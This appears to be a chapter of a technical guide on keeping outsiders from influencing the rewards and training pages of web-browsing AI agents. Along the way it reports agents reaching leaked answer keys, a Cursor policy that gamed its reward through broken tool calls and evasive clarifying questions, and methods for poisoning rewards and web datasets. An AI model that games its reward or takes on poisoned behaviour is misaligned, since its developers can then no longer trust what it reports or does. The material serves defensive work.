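The "before" figures are low partly because the researchers counted a step without a provisional answer as wrong. Accuracy afterwards stayed below 100% partly because some websites list the answer options in a different order. The effect was much smaller across whole benchmarks, inflating scores by up to 4%. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it hardly needed them, since it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it.

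Anthropic found the same problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult search questions. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), an improved detector found three more answers in the best single-agent run that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several cooperating agents, the detector flagged 11 cases. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran those questions again, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, so finding a leaked answer in an attempt doesn't prove that the agent needed it.

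For another test, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers in both the search tool and the page reader. A second model then reviewed every transcript, and staff checked the ones it flagged. A later version of this detector still found three cases the first version had missed. Developers can expect a blocklist to be incomplete too.

Both accounts concern tests, where a leaked answer only inflates a score. In training, it also changes the policy, because attempts that find the answer key succeed more often and the policy learns to search for answer keys instead of doing the research. An outsider can exploit this by publishing correct answers to a public question set and showing them only to visitors who first enter an email address. The grader would then reward attempts that entered an email address, even though every answer it accepted was correct.

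Wang and colleagues recommend closed collections of documents, private or newly generated questions, and complete records of what the agent searched for and read. If a leak still turns up in training, the developer can give the attempt a reward of 0 or drop it. A reward of 0 teaches the policy to avoid answer keys, but also penalizes attempts that came across one by accident. Dropping the attempt avoids that penalty but doesn't teach the policy to avoid answer keys.

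### Users as graders

Some developers use the behaviour of customers as the reward, and then every customer is a grader. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two such systems. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

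0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show a suggestion only when users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

The formula also shows how many dishonest responses an attacker would need. Suppose honest users accept a faulty line of code 10% of the time, and the attacker's accounts always accept it. If the attacker supplies one sixth of the responses, the overall acceptance rate reaches 25% and the expected reward is zero. Any larger share makes the reward positive. Nobody could supply one sixth of the responses across all of Tab's traffic. But if the line appears only in code that uses an obscure package, and Tab shows it 600 times a day,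 the attacker would need only 100 false acceptances a day to reach that share. Even then, 100 responses might be too few to have a noticeable effect on a large update.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar system for Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The policy found two loopholes without any outsider's help. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so the policy learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by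 changing the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because they notice when the work is bad. This is reasonable for honest users, but it doesn't cover people who want the model to learn something harmful. Neither of Cursor's posts reports an attempt to poison the reward, but in 2016 a group of Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cite Tay as a reason to work out what such an attacker can achieve.

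### When a limited attacker can succeed

In their model, the attacker watches a simple learner and can change the reward at each step by at most Δ. The learner keeps a table of how much total reward it expects from each action. What matters is the gap, meaning how much more total reward the best action brings than the one the attacker wants. If that gap is the same everywhere, the results reduce to

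attack must fail if Δ < (1 − γ) × gap ÷ 2

attack can succeed if Δ > (1 + γ) × gap ÷ 2

where γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the learner values later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, an attacker limited to changes of less than 0.05 must fail, and one who can make changes of more than 0.95 can succeed. These two results leave the range between them open.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should design rewards with a large gap between the best action and the others. A shopping agent that buys the wrong kettle loses the whole reward, so the gap there is large. But if it leaks a postcode while buying the right kettle, it loses nothing. The gap is then close to zero, and an attacker needs almost no change in reward to teach the agent to leak it.

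An attacker who knows much less can still do damage. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022), the attacker knew neither the training method nor how the environment worked. The attacker changed the rewards on 0.5% to 20% of steps in eight standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Changing rewards at random usually had little effect, but penalizing particular actions usually left the agent with a poor policy. This agrees with the point about judges, that errors tied to an action matter more than random ones. The method can ruin a policy but can't steer the agent towards one the attacker has chosen.

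The question of when an attacker can impose a chosen policy now has an exact answer for one class of problems. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, studied linear decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Their test looks for a false set of rewards that meets three conditions:

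1. In every situation that the attacker's policy reaches, its action looks better than every alternative by some margin.
2. The rewards for the attacker's chosen actions stay as they really are.
3. The false rewards stay within a fixed size limit.

If such rewards exist, the attacker has to tamper only when the learner does something other than what the attacker wants. This happens less and less often, so the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the length of training. If no such rewards exist, the attacker has to keep tampering, and the total grows at least in proportion to the length of training.

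The way a learner represents its choices can make an attack impossible to sustain, even without a special defence. Suppose a learner describes kettles only by price and assumes that the reward rises or falls in a straight line with price. An attacker can make the most expensive of three kettles look best by making the line slope upwards, but can't make the middle one look best, because a straight line is never highest in the middle.

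Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the prediction on approximate versions of three control tasks. When the test predicted that a task was vulnerable, the attacker imposed the chosen policy in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted that a task was robust, the attack failed in 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the task and the measure of failure.

A limit on the attacker's total effort protects only some learners, and longer training protects only those same learners. Developers of web agents can't assume their agents are among them, because a language model can distinguish far more situations than a linear model can, and none of these experiments used a language model. The theory is also pessimistic because it lets the attacker see each step and set the reward directly. A shop owner can influence the score only in attempts that reach the shop, and only if the grader uses something the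 owner can write.

### Auditing a reward

A developer can remove most of outsiders' influence on the reward before training. For each reward, the developer lists every input to the score, marks those an outsider can write to, and replaces or freezes them. Indirect influence counts too, such as when the agent repeats a seller's claim.

An agent might be trained to find which of five shops lists the lowest price for a certain kettle. In the first version of the reward, a model judge reads the question, a stored price, the agent's reasoning and answer, and the last page the agent opened.

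| Input | Outsider who can write to it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Question | None, if the developer writes it | Keep |
| Stored price | Any of the five sellers, until the developer records it | Save all five pages at the same time, extract the prices and freeze them |
| Last page | The owner of that page | Remove |
| Agent's reasoning | Any site whose claims the agent repeats | Remove |
| Agent's answer | The same sites, indirectly | Accept only a shop from the list and a number |

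The new reward is 1 if the shop and the price both match the stored ones, and 0 otherwise. A short program can compute it, so the task no longer needs a model judge.

The stored price still needs checking, because a seller could advertise a false one on the day the developer saves the pages. If the five prices are £9.99, £27, £28, £29.50 and £31, the median is £28. A rule that flags any price below 70% of the median (£19.60) for human review would catch the £9.99 price, but it would miss a false price of £25. A person can also look for delivery charges and for a listing that is only for a spare lid.

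The new reward still doesn't penalize the agent for leaking a postcode. The developer can subtract from the score when the browser's log shows that the agent sent personal details anywhere, since finding a price doesn't require them. The log belongs to the developer, so this penalty doesn't give outsiders another input they can rewrite.

To check whether the audit missed anything, the developer can take 50 failed attempts, add a sentence to each saved page stating that the agent completed the task, and grade the attempts again. No score should change under the new reward. If the old judge accepts 10 of the 50, the added sentence produces a false pass 20% of the time, which the developer can compare with the success rate of ordinary attempts. The test should also include attempts in which the agent repeats the false claim, because editing the saved page doesn't change what the agent wrote.

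If the developer freezes the price but the agent still reads the live shops, the saved answer goes stale when prices change. The developer can avoid this by giving the agent the five saved pages, or by recording the prices immediately before and after each group of attempts and discarding the group if the prices differ.

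## Choosing between live, recorded and simulated websites

Saving five shop pages fixes stale prices for one task, but a developer planning a whole training run has to decide whether the agent should read live pages at all. Published results give only weak support to the usual argument for live pages, which is that an agent that has practised only on stored or generated pages may fail on the real web. Agents that practised on such pages have improved a good deal on live sites. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks with and without live pages to measure what they add.

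### Training on live sites

*DeepResearcher* made the strongest case for live training, calling it a "fundamental requirement" for research agents that have to work in practice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions from a set of 80,000, with 16 attempts at each question and up to ten tool calls per attempt. Their main evidence, from 2025, compares this agent with two agents trained on stored text, by the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

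| Question set | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.0% | 52.3% | 61.9% |
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 79.1% | 85.0% |
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 53.1% | 64.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| MuSiQue | 27.5% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 65.6% | 72.8% |
| PopQA | 47.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| What the agent searched in the test | Stored Wikipedia | Wikipedia, through Bing | The whole web |

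This comparison does not isolate realism, because the agents also searched different material during the test. The researchers report a benefit of up to 7.2 points over agents trained on stored text, which is the lead over R1-Searcher on Bamboogle. Bamboogle includes questions that Wikipedia can't answer, and R1-Searcher's tool searched only Wikipedia, so it would have struggled with those questions however it had trained. Search-R1 searched a collection suited to Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and trailed by only 1.9 and 1.3 points on them. With 512 questions per set, chance alone could produce gaps of that size. When the researchers scored answers by word overlap with the reference answer, Search-R1 scored higher on both sets.

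Two of the researchers' choices also made the run less dependent on the live web. They removed questions whose answers change, such as who runs Apple now, which made grading easier but discarded the tasks for which live pages are most useful. They also stored search results for a period such as seven days and reused them when a query was repeated. This saved money and reduced the number of requests, which was a constant problem. A single update could require 4,096 searches and page loads at once, which the researchers spread over 50 servers. Search services limited the request rate, and some sites sent the crawler irrelevant content or nothing at all.

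Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *WebGym*, with 292,092 tasks on 127,645 live sites. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads screenshots, and its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks from sites it had never visited in training. When they removed half of the subject areas from training, the best score in that setting fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. Variety therefore helps, but a developer can also get it from recordings of many sites.

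About half of the tasks belong to only 20 of the sites, an average of 2.5% per site. That is close to the 3% of corrupted data that was enough to poison an agent in *Fox in the Henhouse*, although the attacker would have to be the operator of a popular site.

Blocking became more common as training went on. Bai and colleagues used GPT-4o to recognise blocked pages and kept a growing list of sites to avoid. They also told the agent to go to another relevant site if it met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. These measures are sensible, but they shift page loads towards sites that let agents in, and an outsider who wants to influence agents has good reason to let them in. If a third of all loads are blocked and move to the open sites in proportion to their existing loads, an open site's share rises from 0.01% to 0.015%.

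Collecting traces on live sites has the same problem. *InSTA* (2025) describes the pipeline that sent agents to 150,000 sites, chosen from a million popular ones after a language model rejected 85% as unsuitable. The pipeline kept only attempts that were confidently judged successful and had at least three actions, and it dropped any that met a server error, a CAPTCHA or a block. This left 7,463 trajectories, about 5% of the attempts, so a model trained to imitate them gets no examples of how to handle a block.

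The gains of about 150% in generalization need a similar qualification, because the 500 test examples came from the same pipeline as the training data, and the same agent and judge shaped both. On the original WebLINX and Mind2Web tests, adding the live traces made little difference once the model had all the human demonstrations. In a later version of the work, a student with 1.7 billion parameters reached a success rate of 56.9%, higher than that of the much larger model that collected its data.

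*OpenWebRL*, a successor from June 2026, first trains Qwen3-VL-4B to imitate a small set of trajectories from a stronger open model, then uses GRPO to train it on scored attempts in live browsers. If the stronger model also collected its trajectories on live sites, an outsider could influence both stages of training.

### Training on stored pages

Search-R1 is now mainly of historical interest. Its agent searched only Wikipedia, and *DeepResearcher* objects that such a collection already contains everything the agent needs. The agent therefore gets little practice with missing, outdated or badly formatted pages.

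In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) answered part of this objection with a much larger collection of about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. They wrote questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, then fetched related pages from the live web for each question. They deleted the article behind each question so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. They ran all the reinforcement learning on this local copy, with a local search engine.

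When tested with live search on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 55.6% after learning to imitate a stronger agent and 71.3% after subsequent reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning did not use the live web, so the improvement is good evidence that search skills learned on stored pages carry over to live search.

Qu and colleagues also claim that local training matches or exceeds live training. They point to AgentCPM-Explore, another 4-billion-parameter agent, which trained on the live internet and scored 63.9%. Its reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points, and its developers blamed unstable live tools for much of the noise in the reward. But the two agents also differed in their training data. When Qu and colleagues removed their own synthetic questions and kept everything else, their GAIA score fell by 8.1 points,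 from 66.8% to 58.7%, which is more than the 7.4-point gap between the two agents.

The saving in cost is easier to establish. The run made 45.8 million searches and read 27.4 million pages. The researchers estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for this. They put the cost of the local version at zero, but that leaves out building the collection and running the servers. The local version was also faster, taking about 0.15 seconds per search instead of 1.5 or more, and 0.17 seconds per page instead of 7.9.

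*BrowseComp-Plus* is a test, not a training system. *CAFE* (2026) explains that live search makes results on the original BrowseComp hard to reproduce, and that the newer test replaces live search with a fixed collection and a shared search tool. The test has 830 questions and a collection of 100,195 documents, some chosen because they look relevant but are not. In *CAFE*, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 4.4% of the questions exactly right before training, 6.8% after imitation and GRPO, and 7.7% with the paper's own method. Because the collection stayed the same, changes in the web can't explain the improvement.

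Changing the search method raised GPT-5's score on this collection by 14 points, about twice the 7.2-point gain that *DeepResearcher* attributes to live training. Newer collections are far larger. *CORE* (2026) uses a successor with 553 million documents. The successor's makers kept a question only if the collection supports every step of the reasoning.

### Training on replica sites

A stored page works only for requests that someone recorded. If the agent types a different postcode into a form, the recording contains no response for it. Replicas solve this by running working software behind each page.

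*WebArena* (2023) uses replica websites to avoid CAPTCHAs, unpredictable edits and configuration changes, which prevent fair comparisons between agents. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses the same replicas for tedious tasks, such as collecting data from many product pages, because listings and review counts on live shops change too often for the answers to be scored. However, some of WebArena's data were imported from real sites, so a seller's false claim could have been copied with the listings.

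Two systems use WebArena for training as well as testing. WebRL generates new tasks from the agent's earlier attempts, so that the difficulty follows the agent's ability. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, base the reward for each attempt only on whether it succeeds, and they stress the importance of training the agent by imitation first. Both are early work on this kind of training, and success on a handful of replicas is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on unfamiliar live sites.

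*WEBSERV* (2025) criticizes WebAgent-R1 for letting several agents share one server, which can cause interference. If one attempt empties a shared basket, another may fail even though its actions were good. If two of eight attempts fail this way and the other six succeed, the two failures each get an advantage of −1.73, and the update makes their good actions less likely. A replica loses much of its benefit unless every attempt gets a clean copy.

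Other replicas are designed more for repeatability. REAL, a 2025 benchmark, has 11 copies of popular sites and 112 everyday tasks. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best models at the time, using simple tools, completed about 41% of the tasks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a successor with 10 sites and 1,800 tasks. Each task has a fixed starting state, so the same actions always produce the same result, though the model's word choices still vary.

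A replica can still be connected to the internet. *WAREX* (2025) reports that REAL's sites run on Vercel, a commercial hosting service, and that agents reach them over the open internet. A developer who trains agents on these sites has to allow that connection and block all others, or host the sites locally.

### Pages written by a model

*ZeroSearch* (2025) replaces the search engine with a model trained to write both useful and noisy documents, and makes the documents harder to use as the agent's training goes on. It reports better results than training with real search, but *DeepResearcher* concluded the opposite in the same year. Qu and colleagues object that a simulated search engine loses the detail of real pages. It also needs graphics processors to write every result.

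No outsider can edit these documents during training, but the model that writes them learned from web text and can repeat its faults. If many pages in its training data make the same false claim about a kettle, the simulator may put that claim into its search results, and the developer will have no source page to check. Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model during pretraining, and a simulator built on an affected model could carry that backdoor.

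Generated pages can have faults even without an attacker. Real shops often ask for an email address before they show a discount, so a model that writes shop pages may include the same request. Training could then reward the agent for giving out an email address, as with the seller's hidden capacities. Developers should review generated pages for requests and claims, and save the pages so that others can repeat the review.

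An outsider has less control over a simulator than over a live page, because they can't choose which task receives their text, adapt it to the agent's last action or see whether it worked. But one flaw in the simulator can affect every site it generates, while an altered live page affects only the agents that visit it.

### What carries over to live sites

*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of recorded and generated sites. The Apple researchers recorded real sites for one environment and had a coding agent write about 2,800 small sites for the other. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on each and tested it on live sites.

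| Live test | Trained on recordings | Trained on generated sites |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench | 30.2% | 33.5% |

Both versions beat the untrained model, which averaged 24.8% on the three tests. The version trained on generated sites averaged 35.6%. Mixing the two kinds of site did not help further in early trials.

Kar and colleagues decided which skills the generated sites should exercise by analysing attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, and the generated sites have their largest lead on that test. This gave them an advantage unrelated to being generated, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their lead on WebTailBench is nearly as large.

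The training was also less isolated from the live web than the environments were. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 51,700 successful trajectories from a larger model. Kar and colleagues mention time-outs and tasks that had changed, so the larger model apparently collected these trajectories on live sites. The gain of 10.8 points therefore comes partly from live-site data, and a hostile page could have influenced the model through those trajectories.

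The difference between this gain and the 16.7 points in *WebGym* can't be attributed to live pages. *WebGym* trained a model from the same family on live sites, but the two projects used different tests, step limits, prompts and training methods. In *WebGym*, shortening the attempts alone raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%.

| Comparison | What differs besides realism |
|---|---|
| DeepResearcher and agents trained on stored text | Training questions, tools and what the agents searched in the test |
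| LiteResearcher and AgentCPM-Explore | Training data and order of tasks |
| WebGym and Weblica | Tests, step limits, prompts and training method |
| Recorded and generated sites in Weblica | Tasks and the way the researchers chose them |

In a controlled experiment, researchers would record every page that a set of tasks needs, then train one copy of a model on the recordings and another on the live sites. Both copies would get the same tasks, number of attempts and grader, and the researchers would test both on unfamiliar live sites. With a test the size of *WebGym*'s and success rates near 40%, they could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points. Detecting smaller differences would require more tasks or repeated training runs.

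Nobody has shown how quickly an agent trained on a recording gets worse as the web changes. The live tests above don't show whether skills learned in a replica's checkout carry over to real payments. It is also unclear whether an agent that has seen only clean pages is easier to mislead later. A developer can reduce that risk by adding hostile pages to a recording or replica and lowering the reward when the agent obeys them.

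### Comparing the options

| | Live sites | Recorded copy | Replica | Pages written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest, including errors and blocks | Real pages, but only recorded replies | Working forms and databases on a few sites | Wide variety, with invented facts and simplified behaviour |
| Freshness | Current | Date of the recording | Date of the build or data import | Date of the model's training data |
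| Cost | Fees and slow replies on every request | Storage and a search engine, then little per request | Work to build and reset each site | Computing power to write the pages |
| Repeatability | Low | High | High with a clean start for each attempt | High only if the developer saves the pages |
| Harm to other people's sites | Possible with every request | Extra traffic during recording | None if hosted locally | None |
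| Exposure to outsiders | Throughout training | Until the recording ends | Through imported data and software | Through the text the model learned from |

Out-of-date pages can still be useful in training, because the aim is usually to teach an agent how to find the current price, not to store the price in its weights. An agent can practise this on last month's pages if the stored answer comes from the same month. The LiteResearcher result supports this for searching, though recorded pages give less practice with new page designs and access blocks.

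### A rule for choosing

The rule applies to each type of task separately, since many projects contain several.

1. If an action could change something that belongs to someone else, use a replica.
2. Otherwise, use a recorded copy, and make a new one when it becomes too old.
3. Test the trained agent on live sites, but do not train on the attempts from that test.
4. Consider live training only if the agent does much worse on live sites and a better recording doesn't close the gap.

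The third step works because testing doesn't change the agent's weights. A hostile page can still mislead the agent during a test, so the agent needs limits on what it can do.

| Type of task | Where to train | Use of live sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Recorded copies of the pages | Testing |
| Searching | Large stored collection with a local search engine | Testing and collecting new pages between runs |
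| Filling in forms | Replicas or generated sites | Testing with the site owner's permission |
| Transactions | Replica with its own database | Testing that stops before payment |
| Coding with current packages | Isolated machine with a dated copy of the packages | Updating the copy between runs |

Qu and colleagues say that isolated machines set up like production systems have already made large-scale training practical for coding. Even using a package released yesterday doesn't require a live connection during training, because the developer can check the package and then add it to the next copy.

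A small company that wants an agent to answer questions about product recalls might plan 20,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and ten requests per attempt, half of them searches and half page loads. At the lowest prices that Qu and colleagues list, these 1.6 million requests would cost only about $1,200, so saving money is a poor reason to build a large collection for this project. Speed is a better reason, because with 200 requests running at a time, the waiting would total about ten hours on live services and 21 minutes on a local copy.

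Under the rule, the company trains on a recorded copy even though recalls change often. It collects recall notices and related news on one date and states that date in every question. After training, it tests the agent on current recalls. If the agent scores ten points lower on those, the company looks at the failures first. If most of them involve cookie banners or a new page layout, it can record examples of those and train again.

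The second project is an agent that chooses a kettle, fills in the delivery details and places the order. The company can use recorded listings from many shops to teach the agent to compare products. For training on forms and orders, the company needs replica shops with a fresh database for every attempt, so that the grader can check the order without relying on a seller's page. Some replicas should ask for a postcode that the task doesn't require, and the reward should fall if the agent supplies it. In the final test on real shops, the agent stops at the payment page and a person checks the basket.

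## Building a recorded copy of the web that can be trusted

The company training an agent on product recalls can record the pages beforehand so that outsiders can't change what the agent sees during the run. OpenAI has built something similar for its frontier models, an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But a recording keeps any hostile text that was on a page when it was recorded, and it has to respond to whatever the agent clicks.

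### Choosing and recording the sites

The developer chooses which pages to record based on the tasks. For tasks about recalls, it would list the regulator, manufacturer and news sites that hold the answers, then add unrelated pages so that the agent still has to search for the right ones.

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) built *WARC-Bench*, a test of short browser tasks, from 29 real websites that they were able to record. They found that sites often can't be archived if they block robots or use Cloudflare. A recorded copy of the web therefore favours sites that let automated visitors in. Live training has the same bias once other sites start blocking the agent.

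To record a page, a program opens it in a browser and saves every request the browser sends and every reply it gets. One page can require dozens of replies, including text, styling, scripts, images and fonts. An agent that reads extracted text needs only a few of them, but one that works from screenshots needs nearly all. Srivastava and colleagues store each environment in a WARC file, a standard web archive format that keeps the replies together with their technical headers. The developer should save the time each page was captured and should never record while logged in to a real account, because the file would contain the credentials for that session.

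The file format can affect how faithfully a page replays. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) recorded the same traffic in WARC, in HAR (another common format), and in its own new format, then used all three to repeat earlier studies of websites. It reports that the new format reproduced the results more accurately. A developer can run a similar check by replaying some pages in the browser that recorded them and comparing the requests with the original ones.

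### Making the copy searchable

A local search engine then indexes the text of the pages. Searches can be fast even for a large collection. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on several historical versions of the same sites, searches 1.18 million shop items in less than a tenth of a second.

The developer decides which text goes into the search index. If a program extracts the text from each page's code, instructions written in white on a white background are indexed too and can appear in search snippets. Indexing only text that is visible in a browser would keep many of these instructions out, though the agent may still read them when it opens the page.

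A local index also lets the developer estimate an agent's exposure to each site before training starts. The developer could run several thousand likely searches and count how often each site appears in the results. If an unknown forum appears in 4% of the searches, someone can read its pages before training. On the live web, these counts could be out of date the next day because the ranking can change.

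### Replaying requests

During training, a local server searches the recording for replies that match the agent's requests. Exact matching often fails. For example, a request for the second page of a list of recalls may also contain the current time and a random session number, which will differ from the recorded ones. Kar and colleagues remove such changeable parts from the address, the headers and any submitted data before they compare requests. If there is still no match, their server tries progressively looser comparisons.

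Each site needs its own rules, and Kar and colleagues automated most of the work:

1. An agent attempts a task on the live site while the recorder saves all the traffic.
2. A program plays the session back and lists the requests that found no match.
3. It compares each of these with similar recorded requests to see which parts changed.
4. The results become rules for that site, along with dummy replies for requests that don't matter to the task, such as visitor statistics.
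5. The session runs again with the network cut off, and the researchers keep it only if the agent completes the task.

The collection started as a pool of tasks on 146,000 websites and ended as 15,600 recorded environments. The last step removes tasks that were too hard for the recording agent, even if the recording is perfect, so the collection is probably easier than the live web.

Loose matching can also return the wrong page. For example, if a rule ignores the model number in a search form, an agent that looks up one heater can receive the stored results for another and fail the task even though it read them correctly. The server should log every loose match so that the developer can check the most frequent ones.

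### When a page is missing

When a request has no match at all, the replay server that Srivastava and colleagues built displays an error. *TimeWarp* cites such errors as one reason not to test agents on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which also limits how many requests a visitor can make.

If an agent requests a page that is missing from the recorded copy, it is safer to return an ordinary "page not found" message than to fetch the page from the live site. The address can be logged and considered for the next capture. Fetching the page live would again let outsiders influence what the agent reads. One of them could put a harmless link on a page before the capture and fill the linked page with hostile text afterwards.

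Even a low rate of missing pages affects many attempts. The recall project has 160,000 attempts with five page loads in each. If 2% of loads find nothing,

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

of attempts, or about 15,000, will meet at least one error. An attempt that follows a sensible link and fails because of the error gets a negative advantage, so the policy learns to avoid such links. The developer can drop attempts in which a page needed for the answer was missing, and remove tasks where this happens often.

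### Stand-ins for logins, forms and purchases

A recording contains no reply to a new postcode or password, but scripts that run inside the page can still work because the browser has a copy of them. Srivastava and colleagues could therefore test agents on date pickers and sliders, and check the slider's final position with a short program. Actions that need a new reply from the site's server require a stand-in.

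| Action | What the recording can do | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | Return the page if the recorder saved it | None |
| Choosing a date or moving a slider | Often work normally | None |
| Searching within a site | Repeat searches from the recording | Local search limited to that site's pages |
| Logging in | Repeat the recorded login | Built site with invented accounts |
| Sending a form | Repeat the recorded reply | Built form that saves what the agent enters |
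| Paying | Nothing useful | Built shop with test card numbers and its own order records |

Stand-in sites can be simple. The generated sites that Kar and colleagues used have no server and keep the contents of a shopping basket in the browser's storage, so the developer has to clear that storage between attempts. On one site, the agent's task was to change a rider's number from 42 to 77, rename the team and save the changes.

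*MintAct* (2026), a later agent for websites and other software, uses the same two sources, recorded and generated sites. The paper describes the recorded sites as part of the environment, but the 10,000 web tasks for reinforcement learning come from the generated ones. Recordings therefore seem more useful for reading and searching than for tasks that change something.

### Attacks on the moment of collection

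A recorded copy keeps whatever was on the page at the time, whether a regulator's notice or a vandal's edit, and agents read that same version on every later attempt. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get hostile content into collected data. The paper is about datasets for image and language models, but a developer who records pages for agents faces the same problem.

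The first attack, split-view poisoning, works when content changes between the day someone lists its address and the day someone else downloads it. *DataComp* (2023), for example, published links to 12.8 billion images instead of the images themselves. As *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out, everyone who uses the collection has to download the images from the web again, and whoever owns an address by then decides what they receive.

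An attacker can poison a dataset cheaply by buying lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets they examined. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six lapsed domains from each, returned only error messages and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

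New lists are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000, because collecting the links had taken nearly a year. The recall company would create a similar gap if it listed its sites in January and recorded them in June. It should record each site soon after listing it, and check whether any domain has changed hands in between.

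Carlini and colleagues also altered 1,000 of the 400 million images for each of ten target labels, which made an image model misclassify the chosen picture in six of the ten cases. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none. The test doesn't predict the effect on an agent, which has to find the altered page and act on it.

In the second attack, frontrunning, someone edits a page just before a scheduled capture. Wikipedia is a good target because anyone can edit it and it is copied in full on a schedule. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, copying started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could use earlier copies to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied.

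An attacker needs to edit an article just before it is copied, because volunteers may undo an earlier edit and a later one would miss the copy. Allowing for both risks, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits would get into the copy for 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They inferred these rates from past edits and made none themselves. Wikipedia would probably ban an account that made thousands of bad edits, but an attacker targeting a few articles could avoid a ban and try again whenever a volunteer removed the change.

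Dataset maintainers have fixed part of the problem. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool that rejects images with the wrong hash. *DataComp* includes SHA-256 hashes for its images and describes them as a safeguard against poisoning. But three datasets published after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes. Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the 2024 version of the paper does not report that Wikimedia changed its schedule.

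### An edit that lasts one hour

The timing of a capture matters. Suppose somebody changes a live page for one hour during a 30-day training run. The run lasts 720 hours, so if the agent's visits are spread evenly, about 1 in 720 loads of the page will include the edit.

Suppose that 60 tasks lead to this page, and that the developer goes through the tasks three times, making eight attempts at each task every time. The page loads 60 × 8 × 3 = 1,440 times. On the live web, an average of two of those loads would include the edit. If the developer instead records the page once, at a random moment in a 30-day period, the recording has a 1 in 720 chance of including the edit. If it does, all 1,440 loads include it.

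| | Live page | Copy, capture time secret | Copy, capture time known to the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of loads with the edit | 2 | 2 | 1,440 |
| Chance that at least one load has it | 22% | 0.14% | Nearly 100% |
| Loads affected if any are | Usually 8 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

(The live figures assume that the eight attempts at a task run together, and that the 180 groups start at random times.)

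The first two columns have equal averages but different risks. Eight loads would probably do little, while 1,440 could exceed the 100 poisoned examples that were enough in one of the imitation experiments. A secret capture time therefore replaces a fairly likely small dose with a very unlikely large one. If the editor learns the time, the large dose becomes almost certain, and the editor still has to keep the change up for only an hour.

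A copy of many pages can still include some edits by chance. If 720 pages each have an unrelated one-hour edit at a random time in the month, there is a 63% chance that at least one ends up in the copy. Making the copy at a secret time makes it harder for an attacker to target a particular page, but the developer still has to check the copy.

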